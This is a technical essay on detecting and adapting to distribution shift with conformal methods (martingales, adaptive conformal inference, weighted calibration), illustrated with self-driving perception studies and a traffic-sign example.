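*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, 2017) proposes martingales for detecting changes in streams of independent inputs. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) applies the idea to driving, where inputs are correlated. In the simulation, a car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h has to brake for a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. A neural network estimates the distance from camera images, and heavy rain in the images can make the estimate wrong enough to cause a crash.

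Cai and Koutsoukos trained the network on 8,160 images with a rain setting between 0 and 20 and used another 2,040 images for calibration. The rain rose above 20 in 92 of the 200 test runs and stayed below 20 in the rest. The researchers tried two detectors. The first compresses each frame, reconstructs it several times with random variations and computes a p-value from each reconstruction error. At each frame, it adds the logarithm of the martingale, minus a fixed allowance, to a running total. The second computes one p-value per frame, using a network that maps familiar images close to a fixed point, and calculates its martingale from only the most recent frames.

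| Detector | False alarms | Missed changes | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reconstructions per frame | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 18.7 frames (0.93 s) |
| Window of 10 frames | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 17.8 frames (0.89 s) |
| Window of 20 frames | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 13.3 frames (0.66 s) |
| Window of 20 frames, lower threshold | 1 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 12.0 frames (0.60 s) |

Ville's inequality does not explain the low number of false alarms. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that correlated frames would make an ordinary martingale grow continuously even in familiar conditions, so they use a window. They also searched for thresholds that gave a short delay. In the last row, the alarm threshold is a capital of e¹⁶, about nine million. If the p-values were valid and independent, the probability of reaching it in any one window would be at most about one in nine million, yet one of the 108 ordinary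 runs reached it. Correlated frames could explain this, as could a p-value of zero, which the paper's formula allows because it omits the 1 normally added to the numerator and denominator.

Cai and Koutsoukos argue that the p-values in the detector with several reconstructions are independent, but these p-values all come from one frame and so share its difficulty, just as the 20 p-values in CODiT share a window. In one ordinary run, the martingale rose when a speed limit sign that the network could not reconstruct well came into view.

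The results are encouraging for early work, but 108 runs is a small sample. Even if the thresholds had been fixed beforehand, we could only conclude from zero false alarms in 108 runs, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 2.7% per run. The paper gives the length of only one run, which took seven seconds. At that length, a rate of 2.7% per run would mean about 14 false alarms per hour of driving.

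### Changes that come late

A gambler loses money while the input distribution stays the same. With κ = 0.5 and uniform p-values, the natural logarithm of the capital falls by 0.193 per input on average, so after 1,000 ordinary inputs the capital is typically around 10⁻⁸⁴ units. Even if every later p-value were 0.01, the gambler would need 122 more inputs to reach 20 units.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that this delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. In one of their examples, the delay is at least 9% of that time, so a change after 100,000 inputs takes at least 9,000 more to detect. They fix this by starting a new gambler at every input, each with a small share of the initial capital, and adding up all the gamblers' capital. The false-alarm bound still holds if the shares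 sum to at most one. The gambler who starts just after the change has no losses to recover. With shares proportional to k^(−1.1) for the k-th gambler, one who starts after 1,000 ordinary inputs can trigger the alarm alone after nine p-values of 0.01.

The delay then grows with the logarithm of T, the number of inputs before the change. For the full method, which also learns its scores from the data, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the delay is about ln T divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the inputs differ before and after the change. In the example with 100,000 inputs, this is about 280 inputs. They also prove that, under their conditions, no detector with the same false-alarm guarantee has a shorter delay to first order for late changes.

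In a simulation with the factor 0.15p^(−0.85), restarting made the median delay up to about 350 times shorter. This bet is very aggressive and typically loses about two-thirds of the gambler's capital on every ordinary input, so restarting would probably help less with a gentler bet.

These results assume independent inputs before and after a single abrupt change, so they don't cover betting on every frame of a video. A car could instead compute one score per track, for example from the sign's predicted label at a fixed distance, and bet once per sign. The alarm would then respond to changes between signs rather than to the similarity of neighbouring frames. But signs from the same drive share the weather, so fog could still trigger the alarm.

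### An alarm about the stream is not a verdict on a label

A combined p-value tests whether a particular label fits a particular track. If "stop" gets a p-value of 0.01 in every frame of a speed limit sign, that is evidence against "stop", not evidence that the stream has changed. A martingale tests whether the stream as a whole is exchangeable, and an alarm doesn't identify the correct label or the recent predictions that were wrong.

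An alarm also does not show that accuracy has dropped. In a second experiment by Cai and Koutsoukos, attackers painted black lines on the road to steer a self-driving car off course. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69 of them.

Martingales can also miss harmful changes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) simulated a change in how often each class occurs, which lowered accuracy by more than 10%. Only a small fraction of 50 martingales detected it, even when the stream began with ordinary data. Teams that can get labels for a sample of recent inputs should therefore also measure the error rate directly.

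### Adjusting the significance level after each error

When the true label arrives soon after each prediction, the system can correct itself without first finding out whether anything has changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed significance level with a working level αₜ and update it after every input:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(ε − errₜ).

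Here ε is the target error rate, γ is a step size, and errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the level, which makes the next set larger, while a success raises the level slightly. In the next table, the level starts at the target, ε = 0.1, and γ = 0.05.

| Input | Working level | Prediction set | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | Contains the true label | 0.105 |
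| 2 | 0.105 | Contains the true label | 0.110 |
| 3 | 0.110 | Misses it | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.065 | Misses it | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | Misses it | −0.025 |
| 6 | −0.025 | Contains every label | −0.020 |

When the level is zero or below, the set contains every label. Three misses in a row push the level that low, and it stays there for six inputs.

After N inputs, the observed error rate differs from ε by at most

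(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γN).

The proof adds up the first n updates, which gives αₙ₊₁ = α₁ + γ(nε − number of errors). The level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Below zero, the set contains every label, so no error is possible and the level rises. Above one, the set is empty, so every input produces an error and the level falls. The number of errors therefore cannot be far from nε. The argument does not use probability, so it holds for correlated frames, sudden changes and even inputs that an opponent chooses.

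The bound concerns only the average over the stream, so *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual coverage guarantee. It also takes many inputs to become useful. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the step size that Gibbs and Candès used, the bound allows a deviation of 18 percentage points after 1,000 inputs and 1.8 points after 10,000. For a 30-frame track, it allows a deviation of 63 points even with the larger step size of 0.05.

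A larger step tightens the bound and speeds up the response to a change, but it makes the sets swing between too small and too large. Stocker and colleagues describe several ways to handle this trade-off, such as running many step sizes in parallel and relying on those that have recently worked best.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on daily stock volatility with a 90% coverage target. They show results for four of the 12 stocks they tested, chosen because a fixed level had clearly failed on them. On these four, the adaptive method kept average coverage over two-year periods within the range expected from independent errors, while the fixed level missed the target for long periods, for instance for Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. They report that the adaptive method did well on all 12 stocks.

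### What the long-run bound leaves open

Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024), in *Beyond Conformal Predictors*, point out that the proof doesn't rely on any property of conformal prediction. The bound holds even for completely random prediction sets, provided that the predictor returns every label at levels of zero or below and no label at levels of one or above. For example, a predictor might return the empty set at every positive level below one. With ε = 0.1, it settles into returning every label for nine inputs out of ten and none for the tenth, which puts its error rate exactly on target without using the images. A test should therefore report the size of the sets along with the error rate.

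The need for true labels is a greater obstacle for a car, which can't substitute its own predictions. The predicted label has the highest p-value, so the car would record an error only when the set was empty. The working level would rise until a tenth of the sets were empty, and confident mistakes would never count as errors.

### Weighted and block-based calibration

Another way to adapt is to weight some calibration scores more than others. The weighted p-value of a label is the share of the total weight that belongs to scores at least as large as the new input's score, with the new input included in the total. For a long stream, the weights can decline with age. If each score counts 99% as much as the next newer one, a score from 69 inputs ago has half the weight of the newest. This helps with gradual change, but it requires scores from recent labelled inputs.

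Weights can also correct for a known change in the mix of inputs without new labels. Each calibration example's weight is its kind of input's share of the inputs in operation divided by that kind's share of the calibration set. Suppose half the frames seen by the car that has to decide by frame 12 are distant views, but only a fifth of the calibration frames are. Distant calibration frames should get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and the others 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Hennhöfer and colleagues stress two conditions: the relationship that defines normal behaviour must not change, and the calibration set must contain every kind of input that occurs in operation. For example, if the calibration data contain no snow, weighting cannot correct for its absence.

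Block methods permute whole stretches of the stream instead of single inputs, in the hope that the stretches are roughly exchangeable. In simulations by Stocker and colleagues, a version with blocks of two or three inputs fell short of 90% coverage even on stationary series, where ordinary ICP reached 90%. Whole tracks make better blocks because each one shows a separate sign.

In one simulation by Stocker and colleagues, a jump in the mean lowered ordinary ICP's coverage to about 84%. Adaptive conformal inference stayed near 90% with all three step sizes they tried, and so did two schemes with declining weights. A third weighting scheme, which used only the last 50 scores before the jump, covered 81%. Some of these results are hard to reconcile with the methods as described. With the smallest step, 0.001, an error rate of 16% would lower the working level only from 0.1 to about 0.08 over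 the 300 test inputs, too little to restore 90% coverage. And if the declining weights applied only to scores from before the jump, those scores contained no information about it. The code may have updated the calibration scores during testing.

### Choosing by labels and by length

The choice depends mainly on whether true labels arrive during operation and on whether the data form one long stream or many short tracks.

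| Data | True labels arrive promptly | No labels during operation |
|---|---|---|
| One long stream | Adaptive conformal inference, or weights that favour recent scores | A martingale to detect changes, and weights if only the mix of inputs has changed |
| Many short tracks | Calibration on whole tracks, adding new tracks as their labels arrive | Calibration on tracks held out beforehand, and a martingale with one bet per track |

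Traffic signs belong in the bottom right cell. Thirty frames are too few for an adaptive level to settle, and the car gets no labels, so it has to rely on calibration from before deployment. A martingale can at most indicate that this calibration may be out of date. But the manufacturer can collect recordings from its fleet, have people label a sample of the signs and recalibrate on whole tracks before the next software update.
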